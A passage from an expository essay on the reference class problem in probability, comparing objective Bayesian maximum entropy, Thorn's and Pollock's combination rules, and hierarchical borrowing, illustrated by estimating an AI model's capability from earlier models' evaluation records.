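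When pieces of evidence conflict, Williamson's version of calibration works much like Kyburg's covering interval. Suppose a penny looks symmetrical, which suggests a probability of 0.5 for heads, but it has landed heads 47 times in 100 tosses, and the mint reports a frequency of 0.45 for its pennies. Williamson takes the smallest interval containing all three figures, 0.45 to 0.5, and the most middling value in it is 0.5.

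*Evidential Probability and Objective Bayesian Epistemology* (Wheeler and Williamson, 2011) draws connections between the two theories in its title. Williamson's later rule for frequencies applies when there is a single narrowest class and no other evidence is more relevant, but it leaves open how to judge which evidence is more relevant. He suggests that Kyburg's rules could settle this. An evaluator could then find an interval for the probability with Kyburg's rules and choose a number within it by maximizing entropy.

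### A contradiction in the narrowest-class rule

Most objective Bayesians choose a prior by some neutral method and then conditionalize on new evidence. The physicist Edwin Jaynes used maximum entropy to choose the prior, and the statistician Harold Jeffreys used other techniques. Jaynes also denied that there are physical probabilities for beliefs to match. Williamson, by contrast, accepts physical probabilities and rejects conditionalization as a general rule. Whenever the evidence changes, he works out the new limits it places on belief and maximizes entropy again from the beginning.

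His reason is a conflict between conditionalization and the narrowest-class rule. This differs from the dispute between Kyburg and Levi, because it doesn't depend on the strength rule. Suppose 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, while 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. There are no separate statistics for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis. Cheesewright is 21, and the rule seems to give these probabilities that he will develop a cough:

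| What we know about Cheesewright | Narrowest class with a known frequency | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| He is 21 | 21-year-olds | 0.17 |
| He is 21 and has tuberculosis | 21-year-olds with tuberculosis | 0.97 |
| He is 21 and does not have tuberculosis | 21-year-olds | 0.17 |

If we update by conditionalization, all three figures are conditional probabilities from the same prior. The probability in the top row must then be an average of the other two, weighted by how likely he is to have tuberculosis. If s is the probability that he has it, given his age and the two frequencies, then

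0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s)

This simplifies to 0 = 0.80s, so s must be zero. We would have to be certain, without any evidence, that Cheesewright doesn't have tuberculosis. But if s is zero, the conditional probability in the second row is undefined, because we can't conditionalize on something that had zero probability.

To avoid the contradiction, we would have to reject at least one row. Williamson argues that rejecting any of them would let a "mischief maker" stop us from using the rule at all. If we reject the top row, a statistic about a narrower class can overrule the figure for 21-year-olds even when we don't know whether Cheesewright belongs to that class. The mischief maker could then tell us that 35% of 21-year-olds with COVID-19 develop a cough, and we could no longer use 0.17. If we reject the middle row, he could overrule any narrow statistic by quoting a wider one, such as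 the rate of coughs among people of all ages.

The bottom row is the most tempting one to reject, but the argument against it would work against any statistic. If some 21-year-olds have tuberculosis and they cough more often than the rest, then those without it must cough less than 17% of the time. But suppose the mischief maker truthfully tells us that some set of features makes coughs more likely and that Cheesewright doesn't have all of them. By the same reasoning, his probability must be below 0.17, though we don't know by how much. Such features always exist, so the mischief maker could always make this argument.

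Williamson's solution keeps all three rows and drops the single prior. We calculate a separate probability function from scratch for each body of evidence, so the figures never have to average out.

### What a standard Bayesian can reply

A standard Bayesian would reject the bottom row and deny that this causes much trouble. In the track-record example, the frequencies for models that passed and failed the shorter tasks average out to the base rate, since 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30. The evaluator would contradict herself only if she used 0.30 for models that failed the shorter tasks, and she shouldn't do that when she has these totals. In Cheesewright's case, we don't know what share of 21-year-olds have tuberculosis. If it were 1%, the rate of coughs among the others would be 0.16, so learning that he didn't have the disease would hardly change the probability that he has a cough.

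The mischief maker's message about unnamed features is also less informative than it looks. If he looked for features that Cheesewright happens to lack, he could have said the same thing about every other 21-year-old. Since 17% of them will develop a cough, the message gives us no reason to change the probability. If he had chosen the features before looking at Cheesewright, the message would be real evidence and should affect the probability.

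Williamson has a better response to the general Bayesian approach. A Bayesian can treat the probability for Cheesewright as an average of the frequencies in all the narrower classes he might belong to, weighted by how probable each possibility is. But the laws of probability don't fix those weights, so the average could be almost anything. Williamson wanted direct inference to make 0.17 compulsory, but this approach only makes it permissible. This is a problem for Bayesians who allow any prior. Those who follow Jaynes or Jeffreys can restrict the weights, but they then have to defend their choice of prior.

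Williamson's own rule also seems vulnerable to the mischief maker. As he states it, we should use the narrowest class for which the evidence sets any non-trivial limits on the frequency. Suppose we know that between 65% and 75% of some group develop a cough, so the most middling probability is 0.65. The mischief maker then describes some features that make coughs more likely and that Cheesewright lacks. We now know that the frequency among people in the group without those features is below 75%. Because this class is narrower, we should use its limit under Williamson's rule, and the most middling value between 0 and 0.75 is 0.5. Kyburg's strength rule would prevent this change, because under it a vague interval that contains a more precise one has no effect. Williamson therefore has a good reason to adopt Kyburg's rules rather than treat them as an optional addition.

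Williamson and Christian Wallmann also give an example in which two probabilities rest on evidence of very different quality. We have good evidence that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and weak evidence for a probability of 0.3 that a man's cancer will return. We then learn that either both will happen or neither will. If the earlier probability of both was a, the earlier probability of neither was 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 + a, which is also a. Conditionalizing therefore changes the probability of rain to 0.5. Wallmann and Williamson think it should be allowed to stay above 0.5, because the evidence about rain was better. A Bayesian could accept 0.5, but the example shows that two probabilities alone don't indicate how good the evidence for them is.

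The two ways of updating agree in many ordinary cases. Williamson shows that they do so if, among other conditions, the evidence is an event that already had a probability, and its only effect is to make that event certain. They can differ when the evidence is itself about probabilities. In Bas van Fraassen's example, a soldier, Judy Benjamin, is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two held by the Red army and two by the Blue. She learns that if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in the Red headquarters area is 3/4. Maximum entropy lowers her probability of being in Red territory from 0.5 to 0.468, although she has learned nothing that seems to favor Blue.

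Critics including Abner Shimony, Seidenfeld and Brian Skyrms have treated such disagreements with conditionalization as a reason to reject maximum entropy. Williamson draws the opposite conclusion. He says the complaint about Judy Benjamin assumes that she should stay neutral between the two armies, whereas under his norm she should be neutral among the four areas. The result is therefore consistent with his theory, but it is still strange, and it shows how much depends on which possibilities we list.

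### The track record and the choice of outcomes

In the track-record example, the new model's interval of 0.11 to 0.75 contains 0.5, so the maximum entropy principle gives the capability claim a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the evaluator's report form has three outcomes instead of two. A model has no capability if it solves less than a tenth of the target tasks, partial capability if it solves at least a tenth but less than half, and full capability if it solves at least half. The capability claim is true only if the model has full capability. Without evidence, maximum entropy gives each outcome a probability of one third. One third also lies between 0.11 and 0.75, so the probability of full capability stays the same once the evaluator uses the record.

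| Evidence used | Permitted interval | Probability with two outcomes | Probability with three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| All earlier models | 0.22 to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Class 1 (task) | 0.45 to 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Class 2 (elicitation) | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Class 3 (date) | 0.42 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Classes 1, 2 and 3 | 0.11 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

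The answer from all three classes is the same as the answer from no evidence, whichever list of outcomes the evaluator uses. With two outcomes, it remains 0.5 even if we use 99% intervals, apply Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg's modified rule, or have unlimited data that narrow the interval to between 0.20 and 0.60. This stability is not reassuring, because it comes from ignoring everything about the record except whether the interval includes 0.5, so someone who sees only the final number can't tell whether the evaluator studied 100 models or none.

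Evidence affects the answer when it points clearly in one direction. Class 2 alone gives 0.33. Class 1 alone gives 0.5, even though its frequency is 0.60, because its interval includes 0.5. With ten times as many models and the same frequency, the interval for class 1 would start at 0.55, and the answer would be 0.55.

These figures also depend on how we treat a confidence interval. Williamson noted in 2009 that the evidence may favor the central value of a confidence interval, in which case the entropy norm would not be needed to choose a value. On that view, class 2 alone should give about 0.20 instead of 0.33, and class 1 alone about 0.60. In later work, however, he takes the value nearest to 0.5 from a confidence interval and sets the confidence level according to the person's aims. Both approaches give 0.5 for the three classes together, because even the observed frequencies of 0.20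 and 0.60 lie on either side of 0.5.

### Dependence on language

The difference between 0.5 and 0.33 illustrates a long-standing objection to maximum entropy, that its results depend on the language we use to describe the possibilities. In an example that Williamson discusses, someone knows nothing about a book's color. If the only statement in the language is "the book is colorful", the probability that it is not colorful is 1/2. If the language instead has separate statements that the book is red, blue and green, the book is not colorful exactly when all three are false. This is one of eight combinations of true and false, so its probability is 1/8.

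Williamson reports that the logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská would reply by putting all four statements into one language and adding the definition that a colorful book is one that is red, blue or green. Williamson says this restores the probability of 1/2, but it doesn't. The definition allows eight combinations, and entropy is highest when all eight are equally probable. Only one of them describes a book that isn't colorful, so the probability that the book isn't colorful is 1/8.

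Maximum entropy gives different results when someone divides an existing possibility more finely, but not every change of language has this effect. Adding an unrelated statement, such as whether the model's developer is based in Canada, would leave the probability of the capability claim at 0.5.

No other way of choosing a probability would remove the problem completely. Williamson cites a theorem by Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller. It shows that a method that respects the evidence, ignores irrelevant information and gives the same results in every language must permit every probability that fits the evidence. In our example, that would mean going back to the interval from 0.11 to 0.75.

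Williamson's main reply is that a language contains knowledge, so dependence on language is not a fault. People who have dozens of words for snow probably live somewhere snowy. He also uses an example from the philosopher Colin Howson about two objects that may or may not have some property. If we can tell the objects apart, there are four possibilities, and at least one object has the property in three of them, so the probability that at least one has it is 3/4. If we can't, there are three possibilities (neither, one or both have it), and the probability is 2/3. Some particles in physics are indistinguishable and others are not, so choosing between these languages can reflect knowledge about the world.

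The reply is less convincing when the language comes from a report form. Whoever divided incapable models into "none" and "partial" may have wanted clearer reports, without knowing how common either outcome is. Williamson also accepts that probabilities may depend on a person's purposes, which could justify using two outcomes if a team at a company has only two options, such as releasing a model or holding it back. But another team at the company might be choosing among three levels of safeguards. The two teams could then give different probabilities to the same capability claim on the same evidence, and neither would be mistaken by Williamson's standards.

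### Gaps in the permitted range

Wheeler (2012), in *Objective Bayesian calibration and the problem of non-convex evidence*, raises a different problem. Williamson's calibration norm needs a *convex* set of probability distributions, which means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. An interval is convex, but qualitative evidence can permit a set that isn't.

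Suppose an evaluator learns that a model's successes on two tasks are independent. This is true if the model solves each task with probability 0.9 and both with probability 0.81, or if the figures are 0.1 and 0.01. The even average of these two distributions gives each task a probability of 0.5 and both together 0.41. Independence would require 0.25, so the evidence rules out the average.

Williamson fills such gaps by taking the *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains all the permitted distributions. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016), a paper comparing ways of staying neutral, explains the appeal of this. If we know that some matter is already settled but not which way, its chance is now either 0 or 1. The hull lets us assign a probability of 0.5, which seems sensible, instead of having to be certain of one answer or the other. However, the permitted set then contains distributions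 that can't be the true chances, and maximum entropy may select one of them.

The same paper describes a coin that came from one of three machines. Machine A makes coins with a chance of heads between 0.48 and 0.52, machine B between 0.54 and 0.72, and machine C between 0.68 and 0.84. Williamson's method gives 0.5 for heads, the same answer it would give if machine A were the only one. It still gives 0.5 if there are fifty machines of type C and only one each of types A and B.

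In *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian* (2015), Masterton proposed staying neutral among the hypotheses about the chance, which amounts to averaging all the permitted values instead of choosing the most middling one. For the three coin machines, this gives a probability of heads of about two thirds. This method also ignores the number of machines, so *Invariant Equivocation* suggests first giving each of the 52 machines the same probability and then averaging within each machine's range, which gives 0.75.

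For the new AI model, the average of the interval from 0.11 to 0.75 is 0.43. Unlike the maximum entropy answer, this differs from the 0.5 we would give without evidence, so the record has some effect. The average still depends on the list of outcomes, though less than the maximum entropy answer does. It falls to 0.37 if there are three outcomes and we weight equally all the distributions that fit the interval. It also depends heavily on the ends of the interval, which depend on the confidence level and on which classes Kyburg's rules eliminated.

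### Adding mechanisms and the full record

Wallmann and Williamson have applied several approaches to the reference class problem, including objective Bayesianism, a combinatorial method from Pollock, and a machine-learning method based on individuals similar to the one in question. They consider it most promising to combine objective Bayesianism with evidence about mechanisms, the processes that produce an outcome. In separate work on conflicts between narrow statistics and precise ones, Wallmann argues that Kyburg and Teng's approach gives unreasonable probabilities, and he proposes a Bayesian solution with a prior he considers natural.

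An evaluator could read the transcripts of the failed attempts under bare prompting to find out why they failed. If the new model made sensible plans but had no way to run code, its failure is weak evidence about what it could do with tools, and class 2 becomes less relevant. Dropping class 2 would then remove much of the disagreement between the classes, but the answer would not change, because the intervals for classes 1 and 3 both contain 0.5. If the model instead kept losing track of its plan, tools might not help, and class 2 becomes more relevant. An evaluator who then relied on class 2 alone would give 0.33.

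The evaluator can make better use of the record by including the three features in the language, then choosing the distribution of capability and features across models that has the highest entropy given the recorded totals. In this distribution, the features are independent of each other among capable models and among incapable ones. Of every 100 models, about 4.8 are capable and have all three features, while about 1.6 have all three features but not the capability. The frequency of the capability in the overlap class is therefore 0.75. The random-worlds method of Bacchus and colleagues, which counts the possible worlds that fit the statistics, also leads to maximum entropy in cases like this.

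This answer uses every total in the record, including the base rate that Kyburg's rules discarded, and it is higher than the frequency in any of the three classes. But it assumes an independence that nobody has observed. Among capable models, those that pass short tasks with tools may well be less likely to fail under bare prompting, and we can't tell from the totals whether they are.

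## Combining conflicting frequencies by formula

The figure of 0.75 comes from treating each class as a piece of evidence and combining the frequencies, instead of choosing one class or reporting how far apart the classes are. Several formulas do this, and on the track-record example they give answers from 0.36 to 0.75.

### Thorn's rule

In 2019 Thorn illustrated his formula with the example of Robert, who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor of a building. In that building, 60% of the people in south-facing apartments own a car, as do 40% of the people on the third floor. There are no figures for people in both groups.

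Like Loui, Thorn pairs members of one class with members of the other and keeps only the pairs that agree, which here means that both people own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these. If the two frequencies are r₁ and r₂, a share r₁r₂ of all possible pairs consists of two owners and a share (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) consists of two non-owners. Among the pairs that agree, the share of owners is therefore

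r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

With 0.6 and 0.4, both shares are 0.24, so the probability that Robert owns a car is 0.5.

This is equivalent to Loui's formula. Thorn defends it on the grounds that more specific classes take priority. Every pair in the new class has a first member from a south-facing apartment and a second from the third floor, but the class excludes the many such pairs in which only one member has a car. By Thorn's definition, the class of pairs is therefore narrower than either original class and takes priority over both. A known frequency for the actual overlap of the two original classes would take priority over the frequency for pairs, because the overlap is even narrower.

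Thorn also argues that the results are sensible. Evenly balanced frequencies, such as 0.6 and 0.4, give 0.5, while 0.4 and 0.7 give 0.61 because the evidence favors the property overall. Adding a class with a frequency of 0.5 does not change the result. Two frequencies above one half reinforce each other, so 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.78, which is outside Kyburg and Teng's covering interval of 0.6 to 0.7. Thorn thinks Kyburg and Teng should accept this, since the class of pairs takes precedence under their own richness rule. He does not claim that 0.78 is the frequency in the overlap, which could be almost anything. He considers this ignorance no worse than not knowing whether the individual has the property, which we never know when making a direct inference.

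The track-record example shows a weakness in this defense. Classes 1 and 2 have 40 and 50 models, so there are 2,000 possible pairs. Both models are capable in 240 of these pairs and neither is in 640, which gives 240/880, or 0.27. But the evaluator wants to know about models that are in both classes, which correspond to pairs that match a model with itself. The totals in the record allow at most 26 such pairs (10 capable and 16 not). The accuracy argument for narrow classes shows that 0.27 is the best single figure for all 880 pairs, but at least 854 of them contain two different models, and nobody ever has to judge such a pair. The argument doesn't show that 0.27 is a good figure for the pairs that match a model with itself.

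Another objection, from a referee, is that if Thorn's argument allows pairs, it should also allow triples. We could take one model from class 1 and two from class 2, and keep the triples in which all three agree. This class is narrower than the class of pairs, and its frequency is 0.09 instead of 0.27 because it counts the evidence from class 2 twice. Thorn replies that requiring the second and third members to be the same model gives a still narrower class, whose frequency is 0.27 again. Both sides could continue with longer and longer lists, so he proposes a limit on their length that preserves his answer. He has no direct argument for the limit, but he points out that without one, every direct inference would be defeated, since we could pair any class with itself and turn a frequency of 0.6 into 0.69.

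This is a fair reply, but it only prevents the evaluator from counting one class twice. Two classes with different names and nearly the same members would still count as two pieces of evidence.

### Counting possible worlds

Bacchus and colleagues derived the same formula with a different method, called random worlds. They start with a list of properties and some number of individuals, and consider every way of distributing the properties among the individuals. Each distribution is a possible world, and all worlds are equally probable. They then discard the worlds that don't fit our knowledge. The probability of a claim is the share of the remaining worlds in which it is true. Since the number of individuals is usually large but unknown, they take the limit of this share as the number grows.

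They prove that the method gives Thorn's formula, extended to any number of classes, if any two of the classes share only the individual in question. To see why, suppose class 1 has 40 models, of which 24 are capable, class 2 has 50, of which 10 are capable, and the new model is the only one in both. Of the possible choices of which 24 models in class 1 are capable, 24/16, or 1.5, times as many include the new model as leave it out. For class 2 the ratio is 10/40, or 0.25. Because the classes share no other model, any arrangement of one can be combined with any arrangement of the other, so the ratios multiply. The result is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.27.

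The result also holds if the overlap is very small compared with the classes. Bacchus and colleagues note that the formula is then the same as Dempster's rule of combination, a well-known method for merging independent evidence. They call this "the very special case", and the track record doesn't meet its conditions for two reasons. Classes 1 and 3 share at least 12 models, or 40% of class 3. The evaluator also knows the base rate, while the theorem assumes that nothing is known about how common the capability is overall.

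The same kind of count shows the effect of the base rate. If the new model is capable, it adds one to the count of capable models in each class but only one to the overall count, so there must be one more capable model outside the two classes than if it were incapable. When capability is rare, many otherwise incapable models outside the classes could be that extra one, so more worlds fit the new model being capable. This divides the ratio of 0.375 by the odds that a model outside both classes is capable. If the classes are a small part of the population, those odds are nearly the same as the odds for the whole population.

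Assuming a base rate of one half when the true rate is unknown isn't quite neutral. Pollock's *Joint Probabilities* discusses two sources that give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 for a temperature of 8°C. Dempster's rule combines these into 0.14. Pollock gets 0.21, because two low figures are some evidence that the base rate is low too. The random-worlds method also gives 0.21 if we know nothing about the size of the overlap.

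### Adding the base rate

Bayes's theorem accounts for the base rate directly. The calculation is easiest with *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the track-record example, a randomly chosen model has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. In class 1 the odds are 1.5, so passing the shorter tasks multiplies them by 3.5. A release date in the past year also multiplies them by 3.5, and failure under bare prompting multiplies them by 0.58.

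Suppose that membership of the three classes is independent among capable models, and also among incapable ones. We can then apply all three factors to the base-rate odds, which gives 3.06, or a probability of 0.75. An equivalent method is to multiply the odds in the classes and divide by the base-rate odds once for every class after the first:

odds = o₁ × o₂ × o₃ / o₀²

Here o₀ is the base-rate odds, and the others are the odds in the three classes. The answer matches the maximum entropy answer from the previous section because both methods make the same independence assumption.

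Thorn defers cases with three or more classes to later work. The natural extension of his rule is to multiply the odds without dividing by anything, as in the theorem of Bacchus and colleagues.

| Classes combined | Thorn's rule | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The columns differ because Thorn's rule is the base-rate rule with a base rate of one half. A class with a frequency of 0.5 therefore has no effect on Thorn's result, even though membership of such a class would more than double the odds for a model in this record. In a medical example from Pollock, a disease affects 10% of patients, and a positive result on either of two tests raises the probability to 40%. If both tests are positive, the base-rate rule gives 80%. With a base rate of one half, the formula gives 31%, so the second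 positive test would lower the probability of disease.

Irrelevant facts also change the answer Thorn's rule gives. Suppose 30% of models whose names start with a vowel have the capability, the same share as among all models. The base-rate rule ignores this fact, as it should. But Thorn's rule combines 0.6 from class 1 with 0.3 and gets 0.39, and a second such fact lowers the answer to 0.22. Whenever the base rate is below one half, his rule gives a lower answer than the base-rate rule. For a rare and dangerous capability, the error would always understate the risk.

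Thorn discusses the version of the base-rate rule that Pollock defended. Pollock's argument for it also relies on counting. In a very large population, almost every choice of three sets with the given frequencies gives a frequency in the overlap close to the rule's answer. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, gives a simpler case. Of all the subsets of a set of ten million objects, 99% have a size within about 0.08% of five million.

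Thorn objects that this makes us almost certain of the frequency in the overlap on very little evidence. The objection seems right, because evaluators don't choose classes at random. They look at short-task results because they expect them to relate to other results. Pollock similarly concedes that, in the cases that interest us, other information will almost always override his simpler principle that a frequency is one half by default. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann, 2017) also argues that counting arbitrary subsets, as Pollock and Thorn have both done, gives unreasonable probabilities. An evaluator can still use the base-rate rule as a best guess without accepting Pollock's near-certainty.

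Thorn also complains that the rule gives strange answers when the base rate is extreme. If 1% of a population has some property, two classes with frequencies of 0.5 combine to give 0.99. This is less strange than it looks, because each class raises the odds from 1 to 99 to even, so two independent pieces of evidence of that strength should raise them to 99 to 1. Thorn accepts that base rates can matter. In one of his examples, two classes each have a frequency of one half, together they contain everything, and the base rate is two thirds, which implies that nothing in the overlap has the property. He replies that we then know the frequency in the overlap, and his own rule isn't meant for such cases.

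Pollock's widest class, as Thorn describes it, is the set of all objects, where almost any property is rare. An evaluator would use a smaller population, but the results would still depend heavily on which one. Suppose we add 900 old models to the track record, all of which lacked the capability, failed the shorter tasks and failed under bare prompting. The base rate falls to 0.03 and the frequency in class 2 falls to 0.01. The base-rate rule now gives 0.96 instead of 0.75, and Thorn's rule gives 0.02 instead of 0.36. The frequency in the overlap of the three classes is unchanged, because none of the added models is in it.

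The base-rate rule goes wrong because the added models make the independence assumption much less accurate. Most incapable models are now both old and unable to do the shorter tasks, so recent release and short-task success are correlated among incapable models. The rule therefore needs a population of fairly similar models, and choosing that population is another reference class problem.

### Dependence and double counting

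Pollock tested the base-rate rule on people. Thirteen subjects had five seconds to scan each of 100 paragraphs for the words "box" and "cat". For each pair of subjects, the rule predicted how likely a word was to be absent when neither had seen it. Across the 78 pairs, the ratio of observed to predicted frequency averaged 0.995. The result is encouraging, but the test was not a hard one. If one person's failure to see a word made its absence 90% likely, for example, the base-rate rule would predict 98% for "box" and Thorn's rule 99%. People scanning separately for a word are also more independent of each other than most AI test results are.

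When independence fails, two ratios are enough to correct the answer for a pair of classes. α is the share of capable models in the first class that also belong to the second, divided by the share of all capable models that belong to the second. β is the same ratio for incapable models. Pollock shows that multiplying the base-rate rule's odds by α/β gives the correct odds.

If classes 1 and 3 are independent in this sense, we would expect about 14.4 capable models and 2.7 incapable ones in both, a frequency of 0.84. But if every model from the past year passed the shorter tasks, all of class 3 lies inside class 1. The overlap is then class 3 itself, with 18 capable models and 12 incapable ones, a frequency of 0.60. In that case α is 1.25 and β is about 4.4, so the correction multiplies the odds by 0.29. If class 2 is still independent of the other two, the answer for all three classes falls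 from 0.75 to 0.47.

This arrangement fits every total in the record and is plausible, since newer models tend to do better on easy tests whether or not they can do hard ones. The base-rate rule counted the same progress twice, as a test result and as a release date.

Results from different tests can depend on each other for several reasons:

- Two benchmarks may share questions, or take them from the same public source, so that passing both is partly a single success.
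- Training data may contain published solutions to several benchmarks. Incapable models can then pass all of them, which raises β and makes the combined answer too high.
- Several tests may use the same agent software. If it cuts off long outputs, capable models will fail again and again for the same reason, and the failures are weaker evidence against the capability than the rule implies.
- A developer may run ten tests and publish the two best results. The published passes then partly reflect which results the developer chose to report, and the evaluator never sees the failures.

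The same problem affects expert opinions. Philosophers who study disagreement use a rule called *upco*, which multiplies the odds that two people give to a claim. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), for opinions about objective chance this "effectively adds your interlocutor's evidence to your own". If two evaluators each give a capability claim a probability of 0.6, upco gives 0.69. That makes sense if they ran separate tests, but if both read the same report from the developer, the probability should stay at 0.6.

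Pollock thinks independence is usually a reasonable assumption for signs of a condition, such as medical tests, but not for causes. Poisoning and shooting can each kill someone, but if we know that a dead man was shot, his death is much weaker evidence that he was also poisoned. Signs can also be dependent, for example when some cases are easier to detect than others. He suggests dividing the cases into groups within which independence is more plausible, applying the rule in each group and combining the results. An evaluator could separate models by agent software or by whether their training data contained the test questions. But each group needs its own frequencies, and dividing a record of 100 models soon leaves too few in each group to estimate them.

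The evaluator could instead look for models that belong to more than one class and measure the dependence. If an overlap contains a capable models and b incapable ones, the odds there are uncertain by a factor of roughly

exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

in either direction, at the 95% level. To know the odds within a factor of two, the evaluator needs about 32 models if they are evenly divided. If 84% of them are capable, as the base-rate rule predicts for classes 1 and 3, the number rises to about 60, because the rarer kind of model limits the precision. Under independence, the record would contain only about 17 models in both classes, so it would have to be three and a half times as long.

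Models with all three features are scarcer. The evaluator would need about 22 of them for an 80% chance of telling a true frequency of 0.75 from one of 0.47. That is also the most the record could contain, and under independence it would contain only about six. With enough of these models, the evaluator could use their frequency directly instead of a formula. Checking the classes two at a time is more practical. The evaluator could count how many of the 16 incapable models in class 1 came out in the past year, which requires only their release dates and no new tests. A count near three would mean the record is closer to independence, and a count near twelve would mean it is closer to complete overlap.

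## Weighting older and less similar results

All the methods so far count an earlier model's results either in full or not at all, depending on whether the model belongs to the class. Many statisticians would reject that choice, because a test of last year's version of a model is usually some evidence about this year's version, though weaker evidence than a test of the new model itself. On this view, the evaluator should specify how relevant the earlier results are in a statistical model, where other people can see it. *Borrowing* means using results on other models, tasks or dates, usually at reduced weight, in an estimate for the present case.

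### Exchangeability

Borrowing requires an assumption about how the cases resemble each other, usually *exchangeability*. A set of results is exchangeable for an evaluator if reordering any pattern of successes and failures wouldn't change how probable the evaluator thinks it is. For example, an evaluator who runs ten target tasks in random order, and knows nothing that distinguishes them, should think six successes followed by four failures as probable as any other arrangement of six successes and four failures. The tasks may differ a lot in difficulty, as long as the evaluator can't tell beforehand which ones are hard.

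Bruno de Finetti proved that an unlimited series of exchangeable successes and failures behaves as if someone had drawn a success rate at random and every attempt then succeeded independently at that rate. The first section's calculation, which gave a probability of 0.73 after six successes in ten tasks, assumes that the tasks behave this way.

Whole groups of results can be exchangeable too. If an evaluator has data on eight models and no reason to expect any of them to do better than the others, the models' success rates are exchangeable. Release dates usually provide such a reason, because newer models tend to do better. But the rates may still be exchangeable after adjusting for date, meaning that nobody could say in advance which models will beat the trend.

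The reference class problem remains, since someone still has to decide which cases are exchangeable and after which adjustments. But a poor decision now does less damage, because if the groups differ widely, the statistical model can estimate this from the data and borrow little information across them.

### How a hierarchical model works

A *hierarchical model* is a statistical model in which each group has its own parameter, and these parameters come from a common distribution whose width is also unknown. For AI tests, a simple version is

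log-odds of success = average + model + task + elicitation + date

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds from the previous section. Effects can be added together in log-odds without giving a probability below 0 or above 1. The model term is the amount by which one AI model does better or worse than average, and the task and elicitation terms work the same way. The date term is usually a slope multiplied by the time since some starting date.

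The evaluator assumes that the model effects are exchangeable and come from a normal distribution centered on zero, with an unknown standard deviation τ. Task and set-up effects have their own distributions, each with its own spread. After choosing priors for the average, the slope and the spreads, the evaluator updates all the parameters together, using all the results. To judge a capability claim, the evaluator combines the new model's effect with the effect of the best elicitation, averages over the target tasks, and finds the probability that the success rate is at least one half.

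The spread τ controls the borrowing. Suppose we know the average across similar models, and one model's own result has sampling variance s². The best estimate for that model is

w × own result + (1 − w) × average, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose similar models solve 30% of the target tasks on average, and a new model solves 6 of 10. In log-odds, the average is −0.85, the new model's result is 0.41, and s² is about 1/6 + 1/4, or 0.42.

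| Spread between models (τ) | Weight on the model's own result | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

At a spread of 0.5, about two thirds of models would have success rates between 21% and 41%, so a result of 60% on ten tasks is probably partly luck. At a spread of 2, rates that high are common, so the estimate stays close to 60%. A spread of zero means *complete pooling*, which treats all the models as the same, and an unlimited spread means no pooling. Anything in between is *partial pooling*. Statisticians call the pull towards the average *shrinkage*.

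Partial pooling improves on choosing between a narrow class and a wide one. In the earlier example, with four models and a true frequency of 0.5, the narrow class adds 0.0625 to the expected Brier score, and so does a wider class that is typically off by 0.25. Averaging the two classes' frequencies equally adds only 0.031, provided that narrow classes are above the wider frequency about as often as below it.

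Weighting could also resolve the disagreement over the ten earlier models that share all three features with the new one, five of which were capable. Levi would use only those ten, and Kyburg's rules would give the interval for class 1. Someone who gives the base-rate rule's prediction of 0.75 the weight of ten further models would get (5 + 7.5)/20, or about 0.63. The right weight depends on how far the rates in small groups usually differ from such predictions, which the evaluator could check elsewhere in the record.

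### Counting old results at a discount

When there is just one older set of results, a simpler method is the *power prior*, which Chen and Ibrahim introduced in *Power prior distributions for regression models*. The evaluator raises the likelihood of the old data (their probability at each possible success rate) to a power *a* between 0 and 1. If the old data are *x* successes and *y* failures, they then count as *ax* successes and *ay* failures. The old data count in full when *a* is 1 and are ignored when it is 0.

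In a second invented example, a new model solves 6 of 10 target tasks, and its predecessor, under the same elicitation, solved 12 of 40. If every success rate was equally probable at the start and the predecessor's results get weight a, the new model's success rate has a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, with parameters 7 + 12a and 5 + 28a. The probability of the capability claim is the share of this curve above one half.

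| Weight on the predecessor | Tasks borrowed | Average estimate of the success rate | Probability that the rate is at least one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 0.125 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.37 | 0.025 |

The choice of weight matters a great deal, since including even a quarter of the predecessor's results makes the claim improbable. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes the difficulty of choosing the weight as the main criticism of the method.

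One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to translate it into a spread between models. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, showed that the two methods are closely related, and for normally distributed data with a fixed spread they match exactly. If s₀² is the sampling variance of the old result, the weight is

a = s₀² / (s₀² + 2τ²)

For the predecessor, s₀² is about 1/12 + 1/28, or 0.12 in log-odds. A weight of 0.5 then implies that two successive models typically differ by about 0.35 in log-odds, the gap between success rates of 30% and 38%. A weight of 0.125 implies a typical difference of 0.91, the gap between 30% and 52%. Half weight therefore assumes that new versions rarely change much. In a field where they often do, the lower weight seems easier to defend.

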